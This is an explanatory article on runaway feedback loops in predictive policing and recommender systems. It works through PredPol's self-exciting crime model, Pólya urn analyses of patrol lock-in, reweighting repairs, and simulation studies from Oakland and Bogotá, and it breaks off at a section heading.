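# Runaway feedback loops in predictive policing and recommender systems

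## What is a feedback loop between a system and the data that judge it?

In machine learning, a feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data its operators later use to train or judge it. Machine learning fits a statistical model to past records to predict new cases, and those predictions often shape the next batch of records. A bank learns only whether the people it lent to repay, and an employer learns only whether the people it hired work well. A runaway feedback loop moves the system's estimates further from the truth the longer it runs. Many loops never run away, and a few correct the system's initial mistakes.

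Much of the evidence comes from patrol-forecasting software, which police use to decide where to look for crime, and recommenders, which websites use to choose the posts, videos or products each user sees.

### How patrol forecasting works

PredPol, a commercial product later renamed Geolitica, is the usual example, partly because its makers were among the few vendors to publish their method. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the method and reports trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Two of the paper's seven authors co-founded the company, and three more sat on its advisory board.

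The software divides a police district into squares 150 metres on a side, about a city block. Each time police log a crime of the target types (in Los Angeles, burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles), the records system sends the crime's date, time, type and address to the company's servers. At four every morning the software refits its model to the previous 365 days of records, scores every square, and lists the top 20 for each shift. Commanders print the map for roll call, and officers visit the squares when they aren't answering emergency calls. In the three Los Angeles divisions of the trial, the flagged squares covered between 0.38 and 1.32 per cent of the land.

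The score comes from a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. A burglary makes another burglary nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake does with tremors, and the effect then dies away. For square n at time t the formula is:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θ · ω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over every earlier recorded incident i in that square.

- λₙ(t) is the predicted rate of crime in the square, here in crimes per day.
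- μₙ is the square's fixed background rate, which comes out high if police recorded many crimes there over the past year.
- tᵢ is the date of an earlier incident, so t − tᵢ is its age in days.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off directly. It has to stay below 1, or the chain of aftershocks would never end.
- ω sets the speed of fading. After 1/ω days an incident's contribution has dropped to about 37 per cent of what it was at the start.

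Suppose θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, values chosen for easy arithmetic. A new crime then raises the rate by 0.03 at first, and the increase decays to about 0.011 after ten days. Square A has a background rate of 0.02, roughly seven crimes a year, and recorded incidents two days ago and ten days ago. Its predicted rate is 0.02 + 0.0246 + 0.0110 = 0.0556. Square B has twice the background rate, 0.04, but its one recent incident was twenty days ago and adds only 0.0041, for a total of 0.0441. A therefore ranks above B, although B has more crime over a year. If neither square records a new crime, A stays ahead for between four and five days.

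An officer whom the list sent to A comes across someone breaking into a car and records it. A's rate jumps to 0.0856 and its lead grows to about eleven days. The incident also raises A's background rate more slowly, when the software refits. The software splits each incident between background and aftershock according to how much each contributed to the rate at that moment. Here the background share is 0.02/0.0556, or 36 per cent. Spread over 365 days, that adds about 0.001 crimes a day to A's background rate until the incident drops out of the window a year later. If someone also broke into a car in B that afternoon, the officer was not there to record it.

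The formula has no variable for police presence. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that police may cut a chain of aftershocks short and that the model omits this effect. They propose adding patrol times and locations as variables "to close the feedback loop".

### Discovered and reported incidents

How much the example above matters in practice depends on how crimes get into police records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, distinguish discovered incidents, which police record because an officer was there to see them, from reported incidents, which police record because a victim or witness told them. PredPol's input can include both, so it forecasts where incidents will enter the records. Ensign and colleagues object that the product treats this as a forecast of crime itself. Actual crime is the ground truth, the quantity the system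 is meant to track, and recorded incidents are a proxy for it.

Police records are a loose proxy for crime. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) reviews several decades of work on what they miss. In the American national victimisation survey, which asks people about crimes they suffered, victims had told the police about only 40 per cent of nonlethal violent incidents and 32 per cent of property crimes between 1973 and 2005. Non-white and male victims reported less often than others.

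New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Predictive Policing* (2026) goes further and concludes that algorithms fitted to such data predict policing patterns rather than crime. That seems close to right for drug possession, which rarely has a victim to call the police. It is too strong for burglary and car theft, the crimes in the Los Angeles trial, because most of those records presumably begin with a call from the owner, which doesn't depend much on where police were patrolling. Reporting is still weakly linked to police numbers. Isaac cites a study of 26 large cities in which 10 per cent more officers per head was associated with a 1.54 per cent rise in the rate at which households reported larcenies.

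### How a recommender learns

A recommender starts from logged data, the record of what it showed and how users responded. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes a procedure that most large platforms share. The software first picks a few hundred candidates by a quick, rough method. For each one, it predicts how the user would respond, such as the chance of a like or the minutes watched. It ranks the candidates by that prediction, adjusts the order (so that one prolific poster doesn't fill the page), and shows the top of the list. Then it logs what the user did, and engineers refit the model to the longer log. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code that X released in January 2026 still follows this pattern, ranking posts by predicted probabilities of engagement.

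The system predicts how a user will respond to an item from how similar users responded to similar items. Matrix factorisation, an older method, is the clearest example. It starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each film, with the user's response in each cell. Nearly all the cells are blank, because nobody has come across more than a small part of the catalogue. The method looks for a few hidden attributes of the films, and a matching set of tastes for each user, that together reproduce the filled cells, then uses them to predict the blank ones. Social media platforms have far too many items for this method and use other techniques, but they also work from a mostly empty table. Which cells get filled depends heavily on what the recommender has shown to users.

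### Training, validation and retraining

During training, software adjusts a model's numbers, such as θ, ω and each μ, until the model matches a body of past records. A model can match those records well and still predict badly, so developers also test it on records they kept out of training, called held-out data. Validation is a broader term for any test of whether a system does what its makers claim, using data or trials separate from those used to build it. Retraining, which PredPol did daily, means fitting the model again to newer data, including data that accumulated while the model was in use.

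Mohler and colleagues counted a PredPol prediction as successful if police recorded a target crime inside the flagged square during the shift. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, the software's squares predicted 4.7 per cent of recorded crimes over 117 days on which officers did not have its map. A crime analyst who placed the same number of squares by hand predicted 2.1 per cent on comparable days. These validation results come from the same police records on which the model trains.

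### Three routes from output to data

A system's output can determine what gets recorded. Isaac recounts a simple example that involved no software. In the 1990s the New York police moved their enforcement against public marijuana possession away from transit stations and tourist areas and towards public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. Arrests rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, and those by the housing police rose from none to 3,769. Changes in smoking habits can hardly explain a twentyfold rise. Software that moves officers would change arrest records in the same way. A recommender's data depend even more on its output, because users can respond only to what is on the screen. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, point out that only recommended items receive feedback, and that adding this feedback to the training data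 makes the data less representative with each round. People also look more at the top of a feed, so a click on the first post partly reflects its position.

A system's output can also change what people do. An offender who sees a patrol car may put off a burglary, so there is none to record. Residents respond to police as well. Isaac cites an estimate that 911 calls from minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee fell by 22,200 after officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Similarly, a reader's opinions may drift towards the news that a recommender keeps showing them. The theory of performative prediction covers forecasts that change their own outcomes in this way. It matters whether the software changed the person or only the person's response. Someone may click on a video because it was prominent, without becoming more interested in the subject, but the log records the same click in both cases.

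A system's output can also affect whether its predictions are counted as correct. PredPol's scoring rule counts an offence that an officer witnesses inside a flagged square as a correct prediction. The same offence in an unwatched street is never recorded, so it can't count as a miss. Patrols that deter burglars, on the other hand, lower the score. To address these effects, Mohler and colleagues ran what they called silent tests. In Kent, officers never received the forecasts, so the forecasts could not influence patrols. In Southwest, silent days alternated at random with days on which officers patrolled the software's squares, and 97 per cent of those squares reappeared from one day to the next. That test is free of patrol effects only if a patrol's influence is gone by the following day, as Mohler and colleagues assume, citing evidence that it lasts about two hours.

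The recommender version of this loop is probably more common. An engineer compares a new model with the old one on last month's clicks. If the new model puts an item first that the old model never showed, it gets no credit, because nobody had the chance to click on that item. The test therefore favours models that resemble the old one. Stoecker and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies relied on offline tests of this general sort, which do not account for what happens once the model updates.

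### The Pagan classification

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) divide feedback loops more finely in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They represent a decision system as a chain of components and name each loop after the component that the decision changes. They were able to classify every example in the 24 papers they checked.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
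|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who remains in the pool | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The person's real traits | Recommended news shifts a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The measurements that the model takes as input | Viewing time, which depends on what the recommender offered |
| ML model | Which cases join the training or test data | Police register crime only where they patrol |
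| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

Sampling, feature and ML-model loops mostly concern what gets recorded, while individual and outcome loops concern what people do. The scheme has no separate entry for success measures, which Pagan and colleagues cover in a footnote as a case of the ML-model loop in which past decisions influence the evaluation sample. Several loops can operate at once in one system, so the labels describe mechanisms rather than types of system.

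### Loops that amplify and loops that dampen

Engineers call a loop positive if it amplifies a disturbance and negative if it dampens one. Because other writers use "negative" to mean harmful, "amplifying" and "dampening" are clearer terms. In patrol forecasting, the loop is amplifying if an extra hour of patrol adds more records than it prevents, and dampening if it prevents more than it adds. Suppose a square's score is too high by accident. If officers there mostly log offences that would otherwise have gone unseen, the score climbs further. If they mostly deter offences that victims would have reported, the score falls and the forecast sends patrols to other squares.

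The Southwest trial may show dampening. The software's map had a hit rate of 3.9 per cent on days when officers carried it and 4.7 per cent on days when they didn't, while the rate for the analyst's map barely changed (2.2 against 2.1). Mohler and colleagues had expected a drop, because patrols should suppress some of the crime that drew them. But the drop was only from 46 hits to 38, out of nearly a thousand crimes in each condition, and could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the forecast scores worse when the patrols work better. Dampening can also leave the data misleading, since the records don't distinguish a square that is quiet because police keep visiting it from one that needs no visits.

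Pagan and colleagues built a small simulation in which a feedback loop removed an error in one run and created one in another. A recommender decided whether to show one item to each of 1,000 users, in two groups, and its model was refitted after each round. In the first run, the model began by underestimating the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks fed back into each user's profile, and after 50,000 steps the error had gone. In the other run, the model began unbiased, but a recommendation itself made a click more likely and the lack of one made it less likely. The refitted model drifted until it overestimated the keener group's interest by about 0.2 and underestimated the other's by as much, and then it stabilized. Pagan and colleagues chose the rules by hand, so the simulation shows that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are. The second run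 also shows that a loop can create an error that levels off instead of continuing to grow.

Patrols can deter burglars and turn up drug offences that nobody would have phoned in, in the same square on the same night. A model that uses records of both reported crimes and crimes found by patrols combines the two effects. Ensign and colleagues isolate the effect of recording by assuming that patrols deter no crime and that crime rates stay constant. Their mathematical model represents two neighbourhoods as coloured balls in an urn.

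## Why can a patrol model lock onto one neighbourhood?

Probability theorists use urns to study processes in which each success makes the next one more likely. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* traces the idea to George Pólya, who had the spread of infectious disease in mind, among other things. Ensign and colleagues apply it to a police department with one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn holds a ball for every recorded incident, in the colour of the area where it happened. Each day runs as follows:

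1. The department draws a ball at random, notes the colour and puts the ball back.
2. The officer patrols the area of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn.
4. If the officer finds nothing, the urn stays as it was.

So if 60 of the 100 balls belong to A, the officer has a 60 per cent chance of going to A. The areas' crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, and a visit finds crime at exactly the area's rate. The department keeps only a count of incidents, with no dates or addresses. The share of A's balls is therefore both the department's estimate of A's share of the crime and the probability that the officer goes there. Most of the results below follow from this double use.

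The random draw is less extreme than PredPol's rule of always choosing the top-ranked squares. If the department in the urn model always chose the area with more balls and counted only discovered incidents, it would never visit an area that started with one fewer ball.

### Equal crime rates

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate λ, and A holds a share x of the balls. On any day, A gains a ball with probability λx and B gains one with probability λ(1 − x). New records therefore arrive in the ratio x to 1 − x, which is the ratio already in the urn, so nothing in the process tends to move x towards one half. If A has three times as many records as B, it will on average gain three times as many new ones, although the two areas have the same amount of crime.

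Chance moves the share x less and less as the urn fills. One new ball can shift the share by several percentage points in an urn of 10 balls, but by less than a tenth of a point in an urn of 1,000, so the share settles down. *Generalized Polya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010) gives the standard result that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of bell-like or flat curves between 0 and 1. The distribution's two parameters here are the starting numbers of balls.

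With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split of patrols between A and B is equally likely. With ten of each, about two runs in three end with A's share between 39 and 61 per cent. With 609 and 379 balls, real counts from Oakland, nearly every run ends within three points of A's starting share of 61.6 per cent.

A department with few records ends up with a nearly arbitrary patrol split, while one with many records keeps the split it had, however it came about. If officers spent the previous decade patrolling A more heavily, the urn model preserves that imbalance permanently. Strictly speaking, this isn't a runaway loop, because the error persists but doesn't grow on average.

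### Unequal crime rates

Let A now have the higher rate, and let the urn contain n balls. If A gains a ball, its share rises by (1 − x)/(n + 1), and this happens with probability xλ_A. If B gains a ball, A's share falls by x/(n + 1), and this happens with probability (1 − x)λ_B. Multiplying and adding gives the expected daily change in A's share:

x(1 − x)(λ_A − λ_B) / (n + 1)

The expression is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so A's share drifts upwards whatever the split is, even after x has passed the true proportion, λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B). The drift is zero only when one area has all the balls. Of these two states, only the one where A has them all is stable, because a few balls of A's colour in an urn full of B's would tend to multiply faster than the rest. In the long run A is certain to get all the patrols, for any starting counts and any difference in rates. For example, an area with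 an 11 per cent chance of a find per visit eventually gets every patrol, and one with a 10 per cent chance gets none.

In Ensign and colleagues' urn model, the area that ends up with every patrol is the one with more crime, so the model exaggerates a real difference. But the crime rate enters the model only through what officers find. If they record more per visit in one area for some other reason, the model sends every patrol there instead, even if that area has less crime.

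Janson (2025) also points out in *A note on Pólya urns* that the eventual loser can be lucky early on and hold most of the balls for a while. How long that lead can last depends on the strength of the drift, which becomes very weak as records accumulate because the formula's denominator contains n + 1.

### How long does the lock-in take?

*Asymptotic properties of a multicolored random reinforced urn model* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives a growth law for urns of this kind. In the long run, the lower-rate colour's count grows like the higher-rate colour's count raised to the power (lower rate/higher rate), which is 10/11 for rates of 10 and 11 per cent.

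Start both areas with N records and let the higher-rate area's count grow by a factor g. Ignoring luck, the lower-rate area's count has then grown by a factor of g^(10/11), so the ratio between the two is:

g ÷ g^(10/11) = g^(1/11)

The lower-rate area's share falls to 10 per cent only when that ratio reaches 9, which requires g to be 9¹¹, or about 31 billion. If each area started with ten records, the higher-rate area would need about 314 billion. Even a fall from 50 to 40 per cent, which takes a ratio of 1.5, requires an 86-fold increase in records.

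The theorem is correct, but on its own it gives no reason to worry about two areas as similar as these, because no police department will ever collect enough data to see the result. A wider gap between the areas' rates speeds up the effect only somewhat. With the Oakland rates that Ensign and colleagues use, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, the higher-rate area's count would still have to grow about 11,000-fold before the other area's share of the balls fell from half to a tenth.

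Real systems don't keep their records for ever, though, which changes the answer a lot. PredPol uses only the last year of them. Ensign and colleagues simulate something similar by removing 1 per cent of the balls each day. The urn then stops growing once daily additions match daily losses, at about a hundred days' worth of finds. Because n stays constant, the drift doesn't weaken. In the 10 and 11 per cent case, the odds in favour of the higher-rate area then rise by about 0.09 per cent a day. If the department makes enough visits for luck to average out, the lower-rate area falls from half the patrols to a tenth in between six and seven years, which is a realistic lifetime for police software.

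If old crime records decay, patrols can lock onto one of two areas with equal crime. Without decay, the split settles at some random value and both areas keep getting visits. *Network formation by reinforcement learning* reports a theorem that if Pólya's urn discounts past draws, only one colour is drawn after some point. Intuitively, an area that goes unvisited now loses records as well as failing to gain them, and once it has few enough left, the officer may never go back. *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models* adds that with light discounting, the process looks like the ordinary urn for a long time and then abruptly becomes trapped.

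With one visit a day and 1 per cent decay, the model takes decades to lock onto one neighbourhood if every visit finds about the same number of crimes, and less time if the number varies widely. I would guess that few departments are in danger from this version of the feedback loop, but it is the only case in which the urn creates an extreme difference between neighbourhoods where none existed.

### When residents' reports count too

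So far the urn has contained only discovered incidents. Residents of both areas also phone the police every day, wherever the officer is. Let k be the number of discovered incidents that a day's patrol adds to an area's records for each incident its residents report that day. Ensign and colleagues express the same mixture as a pair of weights, one for each kind of record.

On an average day A now gains λ_A(1 + kx) balls: one part from calls, which doesn't depend on x, and one part from patrols, which does. B gains λ_B(1 + k(1 − x)). The split stops moving when new balls arrive in the same ratio as the balls already in the urn:

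x/(1 − x) = (λ_A/λ_B) × (1 + kx)/(1 + k(1 − x))

If k is zero, the last fraction is 1 and the split equals the true ratio of crime rates. If the two areas have equal rates, the only solution is one half, so even a low rate of reports eventually corrects the arbitrary split described above. The starting counts no longer affect the final result. If the rates differ and k is above zero, the last fraction exceeds 1 for the area with more crime, and that area ends up with more than its proportionate share, but never the whole.

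For the Oakland rates and k = 1, the equation becomes 0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0. Its root between 0 and 1 is 0.599, so A gets about 60 per cent of the patrols, against a true share of 56.7 per cent. Solving the quadratic is better than using the approximate formula at the end of Ensign and colleagues' derivation, which drops a term of the same size as the one it keeps. Other values of k give the following results.

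| Discovered incidents per reported incident (k) | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 (reports only) | 56.7% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% |
| 1 | 59.9% |
| 9 | 77.6% |
| No reports at all | 100% |

When the difference in crime is small, the urn multiplies the gap between A's share and one half by about 1 + k/2. At k = 1 the factor is 1.5, which turns a true lead of 6.7 points into one of 10.

The size of k depends on the offence. A value of 1 means that one officer on patrol finds as many incidents in a day as all the area's residents report. For burglary that is far-fetched, and a value of 0.1 or less seems more plausible. The distortion is then a fraction of a percentage point, much smaller than the errors caused by people not reporting. For drug possession k is very large, and the result is close to the urn with no reports. Ensign and colleagues correctly conclude that reported incidents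 can weaken runaway feedback but can't remove it, but the amount left varies so widely between offences that this general statement is not very informative.

### The simulations

Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with data from Oakland, California, the city Lum and Isaac had used for an earlier simulation of drug policing. They took the areas with the most recorded incidents (609) and the second most (379), and a randomly chosen area (7). They made the balls decay by 1 per cent a day and ran each experiment 1,000 times.

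When only discovered incidents counted, patrols concentrated in the area with the most records instead of settling near the true split. This is largely because records decay. Under the growth law, if no records decayed, the busiest area's share of patrols between the two busiest areas would rise on average from 61.6 per cent to only about 70 per cent after 1,000 days. With 1 per cent decay, the same sort of calculation gives roughly 93 per cent.

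When paired with the busiest area, the area with 7 records has a 1.1 per cent chance of a visit on the first day, equivalent to one visit in 88 days. Its records fade in the meantime, and in roughly a quarter of runs they would disappear before the officer first went there. The department would then estimate that there was no crime in a place where nobody had looked. This can happen to an area with few records even if its crime rate isn't low.

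Ensign and colleagues also tested PredPol's algorithm, because an urn is a crude model of commercial software. They fitted the algorithm to a moving window of 180 days of records, added the incidents that simulated patrols discovered, and ran the simulation for a year, 300 times. It showed the same runaway pattern. This is evidence that the result does not depend on the urn model, since PredPol's algorithm includes aftershocks and background rates and drops old records differently. But these simulations share the urn's other assumptions, most importantly that patrols find crime at the true rate and deter none of it, and they don't test whether those assumptions hold in a city.

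### Discarding some of what patrols find

As a simple repair, Ensign and colleagues propose that the department randomly leave some of the incidents its officers discover out of the data, with a higher chance of omission in the area where it sends officers more often. If an officer had a 90 per cent chance of being sent to A that day, an incident discovered there has a 90 per cent chance of being left out.

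Suppose that both areas have the same crime rate λ and that A gets 90 per cent of the patrols. A's expected daily gain in records is 0.9 (the chance of a visit) times λ times 0.1 (the chance of keeping the record), or 0.09λ. B's is 0.1 times λ times 0.9, which is also 0.09λ, so A's extra patrols no longer bring it extra records. In general, if A gets a share x of the patrols, A gains x(1 − x)λ_A and B gains x(1 − x)λ_B. New records therefore arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates for any x between 0 and 1, and the patrol split moves towards that ratio.

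Survey statisticians have an older method for the same problem, inverse-probability weighting. If a pollster was nine times as likely to reach one kind of person as another, each answer from the first kind counts for a ninth as much. Applied to patrols, a discovery in A would get a weight of 1/x and a discovery in B a weight of 1/(1 − x). Multiplying both weights by x(1 − x) gives 1 − x and x, and these are exactly the chances of keeping a record under Ensign and colleagues' rule. Discarding is therefore inverse-probability weighting done by lottery. (Recommender engineers use the same weights on logged clicks.)

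The department can leave all reported incidents in the data, because they come in whether or not an officer is there. Since the repair changes only the data that go into the software, a department could apply it to a commercial product without seeing the code. In simulations of both the urn and PredPol, the repair stopped the runaway pattern and brought patrols much closer to the true rates.

If patrols are split 99 to 1 between two areas with equal crime, the rule discards 98 per cent of all discoveries, so the department needs many more patrols to learn the same amount. Weighting keeps every record, but a single discovery in the less-patrolled area counts 99 times as much as one in the other, so the estimate fluctuates.

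The match between discarding and weighting also holds only for two areas. If three areas have crime rates in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, their true shares of crime are 57, 29 and 14 per cent. But if the department discards each discovery with a probability equal to that area's share of patrols, the urn drifts towards 67 per cent for the first area and 33 per cent for the second, and the smallest area again gets nothing. A department with hundreds of areas would have to use the weights themselves, or keep each discovery with a probability equal to the smallest share of patrols divided by the area's own share.

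### Where the repair fails

The weights require every area to have a known, nonzero chance of a visit. PredPol's top-20 list doesn't provide this, because the software sends officers only to the squares on the list. Most of the city therefore has no discoveries to weight up. The correction needs some randomness in where officers go, which the urn model has and PredPol lacks.

The correction also adjusts only for how often officers visit. Suppose that A and B have the same amount of crime, but officers in A stop and search twice as many people per patrol and so record twice as many offences. The corrected records then arrive in a ratio of 2 to 1, and A's share of patrols settles at 67 per cent. The department still gets the wrong answer, even though the correction worked as designed, because it has recovered the rate at which officers record crime rather than the amount of crime.

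Training only on reported crimes, and leaving out those that patrols discover, would not solve the problem either, because reporting rates vary from place to place. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe a test by Akpinar and co-authors, who generated artificial crimes for Bogotá and then deleted some to match each district's rate of reporting to the police. Two different forecasting models, trained on the remaining crimes, placed fewer hotspots in districts where people report less, regardless of the actual level of crime. The simulation included no patrols and so no feedback loop, which means the error was present from the start and reweighting discovered crimes cannot correct it.

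The data also omit crimes that patrols deter, a problem that *Censored Semi-Bandits* (2019) models directly. Where patrols work well, the repaired urn therefore lowers the area's share. This is correct if the department wants to know how much crime there is now, but a mistake if it wants to know how much there would be without patrols, which is surely what it wants when deciding where to send officers.

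The last problem is that officers have limited capacity. The urn model assumes that the number of crimes found rises in proportion to visits, but two officers can't deal with five crimes at once. Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, model an extreme case in which each officer catches exactly one offender as long as there are any left. If a district has five offenders and two officers, the record shows two, and the department can conclude only that there were at least two. If it sends seven officers, it learns the true number.

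Elzayn and colleagues build this limit into the estimate. Each day the algorithm finds the average crime level for each district that best explains the records so far, then allocates officers as if that estimate were right. When a district's arrests reach the most its officers could make, the algorithm treats the count as a minimum. Elzayn and colleagues prove that, although the algorithm is trained on its own arrests, it avoids lock-in and converges to the best fair allocation without a separate phase of experimentation, provided daily crime follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events). That assumption fitted well when they checked it on crimes reported in Philadelphia between 2006 and 2016.

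But the results depend heavily on the assumed shape of the crime distributions. If nothing is known about that shape, any algorithm that guarantees a fair allocation must at some point send vast numbers of officers to each district in turn. Philadelphia's reported crimes can't confirm the shape for offences that nobody reports, and the feedback loop is strongest for those offences.

### Should patrols be proportional to crime?

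The true ratio of crime rates is the right target when estimating crime. The discussion so far has also treated it as the right ratio for allocating officers, which is an extra assumption. Elzayn and colleagues note that Ensign and colleagues make this assumption implicitly.

If a visit to B finds crime 11 per cent of the time and a visit to A 10 per cent, and the only aim is to find as many crimes as possible, every patrol should go to B. Splitting patrols 52 to 48, in proportion to those rates, finds fewer crimes, so the urn's own premises don't support that split. Yang and colleagues describe the same kind of urn in clinical trials, where each ball stands for a treatment and good results add balls. These urns are designed to drift towards one colour because that moves nearly all patients onto the better treatment. A patrol model that locks onto B may look faulty, but it is searching efficiently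 for the place with the most finds per visit.

The case against using the model that way depends on how patrols affect residents, not on the mathematics. Patients want the better treatment, but residents of the most heavily patrolled area may not want more stops. Semsar and colleagues, drawing on Michelle Alexander's book *The New Jim Crow*, note that residents of white neighbourhoods often take police presence as a sign of safety, while in Black neighbourhoods it causes fear and can itself lead to aggression. An area left with no patrols also loses whatever protection they gave, although it had almost as much crime as the patrolled area.

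Elzayn and colleagues suggest a different standard, under which two people who commit the same crime in different districts should have about the same chance of arrest. The right patrol split then depends on how police find offenders. If officers stop people at random, the chance of arrest depends on the number of officers per resident, so patrols should be proportional to population, regardless of crime rates. If officers go straight to offenders, the chance depends on the number of officers per offender, so patrols should be proportional to crime. For example, if one district has ten offenders, another has five, and each of six officers catches one offender, sending four officers to the first district and two to the second gives every offender a 40 per cent chance of arrest. Real policing is somewhere between these two cases, so proportionality to crime is one end of a range.

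*Counterfactually Fair Dynamic Assignment*, by Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, makes a third proposal, an allocation rule meant to limit both unfairness and runaway loops. Semsar and colleagues report a comparison with the urn on two areas with crime rates of 0.3 and 0.7, in which the rule sends about 4.5 of every 10 officers to the area with less crime. A proportional rule would send 3.

If the aim is to prevent crime, none of these rules is obviously right. The next patrol should go wherever it would prevent the most crime, which could be a quiet area with one bad corner or a busy one where officers are scarce. Even a well-corrected crime count doesn't contain that information. A department could still use the repaired data to estimate crime and choose its patrols by another rule, as long as it visited every area often enough to keep the estimate accurate.

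## What happened when patrol models were simulated on city crime data?

The urn model has only two areas and one officer, so researchers have tested whether its results hold in a city by running patrol algorithms on data from Oakland, Bogotá, Baltimore and part of London. Most of them had to decide how a simulated patrol affects the crime records, and much of what they found follows from that decision.

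### Oakland

Showing that police records misrepresent crime requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used such a measure for illegal drug use in Oakland. They combined 2011 responses to the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which asks Americans about their recent drug use, with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents built from census data. From these they estimated how many drug users lived in each 150-metre square of the city.

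The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even, so the map of users mostly followed population density. But the drug crimes in police records clustered around West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records and counted the days it flagged each square. The flagged squares were concentrated where police had recorded drug crimes. According to Isaac, patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate.

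The algorithm reproduced this twofold gap from an imbalance already in the records. A feedback loop did not cause it, because the simulated patrols added no new records.

Lum and Isaac added the feedback loop in a second run. Each flagged square had a 20 per cent chance per day of adding extra incidents to the real records, and the algorithm used these in later forecasts. The predicted odds of crime in flagged squares, relative to the rest of the city, rose well above those in the first run.

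The result had to go in that direction because patrols could add records to flagged squares but not remove any. Its size depends on the 20 per cent figure. At one extra incident each time, a square flagged every day would gain about 73 incidents a year. In PredPol's formula, a steady 0.2 incidents a day adds 0.2 × θ to the predicted rate through aftershocks alone. With θ at 0.3, as in the earlier example of squares A and B, that is 0.06 crimes a day, more than the whole predicted rate of either square. The simulation shows what happens if patrols find that much unrecorded drug crime, but Lum and Isaac had no measurement of how much patrols actually find.

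### The dispute over drug data

PredPol's defenders objected that the company did not forecast drug crime. The two researchers replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where both worked. They said they had chosen drug crime because they could check the police records against the survey, and that they expected any reasonable model to give similar forecasts from the same records. They also noted that the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, had asked entrants in a forecasting competition to predict drug crime. Isaac adds that, in emails to the San Francisco police in 2012 and 2013, a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict.

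So drug forecasting was a real prospect, and PredPol's lobbyist was willing to sell it, but this is not evidence that any department used PredPol for drugs. The Oakland result also does not carry over to burglary or car theft, because most records of those crimes come from victims.

The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use any forecasts issued by PredPol. Vendors had not released their raw data, so the published algorithm was the nearest available substitute. The Markup also reports PredPol's general defence that its software uses no data on race, which "eliminates the possibility" of civil rights violations. The Oakland simulation is a counterexample, because its algorithm had no race variable either and still produced the twofold gap.

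Another objection is that Lum and Isaac's survey map places drug offences at users' homes. They reply that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and clubs, and that about 65 per cent of the police incidents were for possession rather than dealing. This is a reasonable defence if the map is meant to show drug use. But police rarely see what people do indoors, and they often find possession in the street. Even a department that patrolled every block equally would have more records from places where people buy and carry drugs in public. Some of the difference between the two maps would probably remain without any bias in patrols, but the study doesn't show how much.

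Lum and Isaac point out that the second run avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where drug users live. They also claim that the algorithm would make even representative data unrepresentative. That is true under the 20 per cent rule, but the urn results suggest a much smaller effect for offences that victims report.

### Bogotá

Victims and witnesses account for about 80 per cent of crime reports and police at the scene for about 6 per cent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). In the two-area urn with Oakland's rates, that mix corresponds to a k of roughly 0.15, which shifts the patrol split by only about half a percentage point.

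The forecasts can still be wrong after the loop is removed. In a passage that the AI Incident Database reprints, Lum and Isaac wrote that differences between communities in how readily people report crime may be a major source of bias. They added that how much of the bias comes from reporting and how much from police behaviour is unknown and probably varies by offence.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, isolated the reporting problem in the Bogotá test mentioned earlier. They used the city because its Chamber of Commerce surveys residents in 19 districts about the crimes they suffer and whether they tell the police. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) describes how they generated the data. They first created a large set of artificial crimes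 with a self-exciting process, the same family of model as PredPol's. They then kept each crime in district d with probability:

p_d = population(d) × victimisation rate(d) × (T / 6 months) / |C_d|

Here T is the length of the simulated period and |C_d| is the number of artificial crimes in the district. A district with 300,000 people and a victimisation rate of 10 per cent per six months should have 60,000 crimes a year. If the process created 100,000, Akpinar and colleagues would keep each one with probability 0.6. They treated the remaining crimes as the true crimes, then deleted the unreported ones.

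Both forecasting models, a moving average and a self-exciting model, shifted hot spots from low-reporting districts to high-reporting ones, some of which had only medium crime. The simulated crimes were also generated by a self-exciting process, so a poor choice of model can't explain the error.

A ranked list makes such errors worse. Suppose district X has 100 crimes a week and victims report 20 per cent of them, while district Y has 60 and victims report 50 per cent. Police then have 20 records from X and 30 from Y. If the department can patrol only one district, it chooses Y, although X has two-thirds more crime.

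This kind of error would grow over time only if fewer patrols in X also made its residents less likely to call the police.

### Hot spots from random crime

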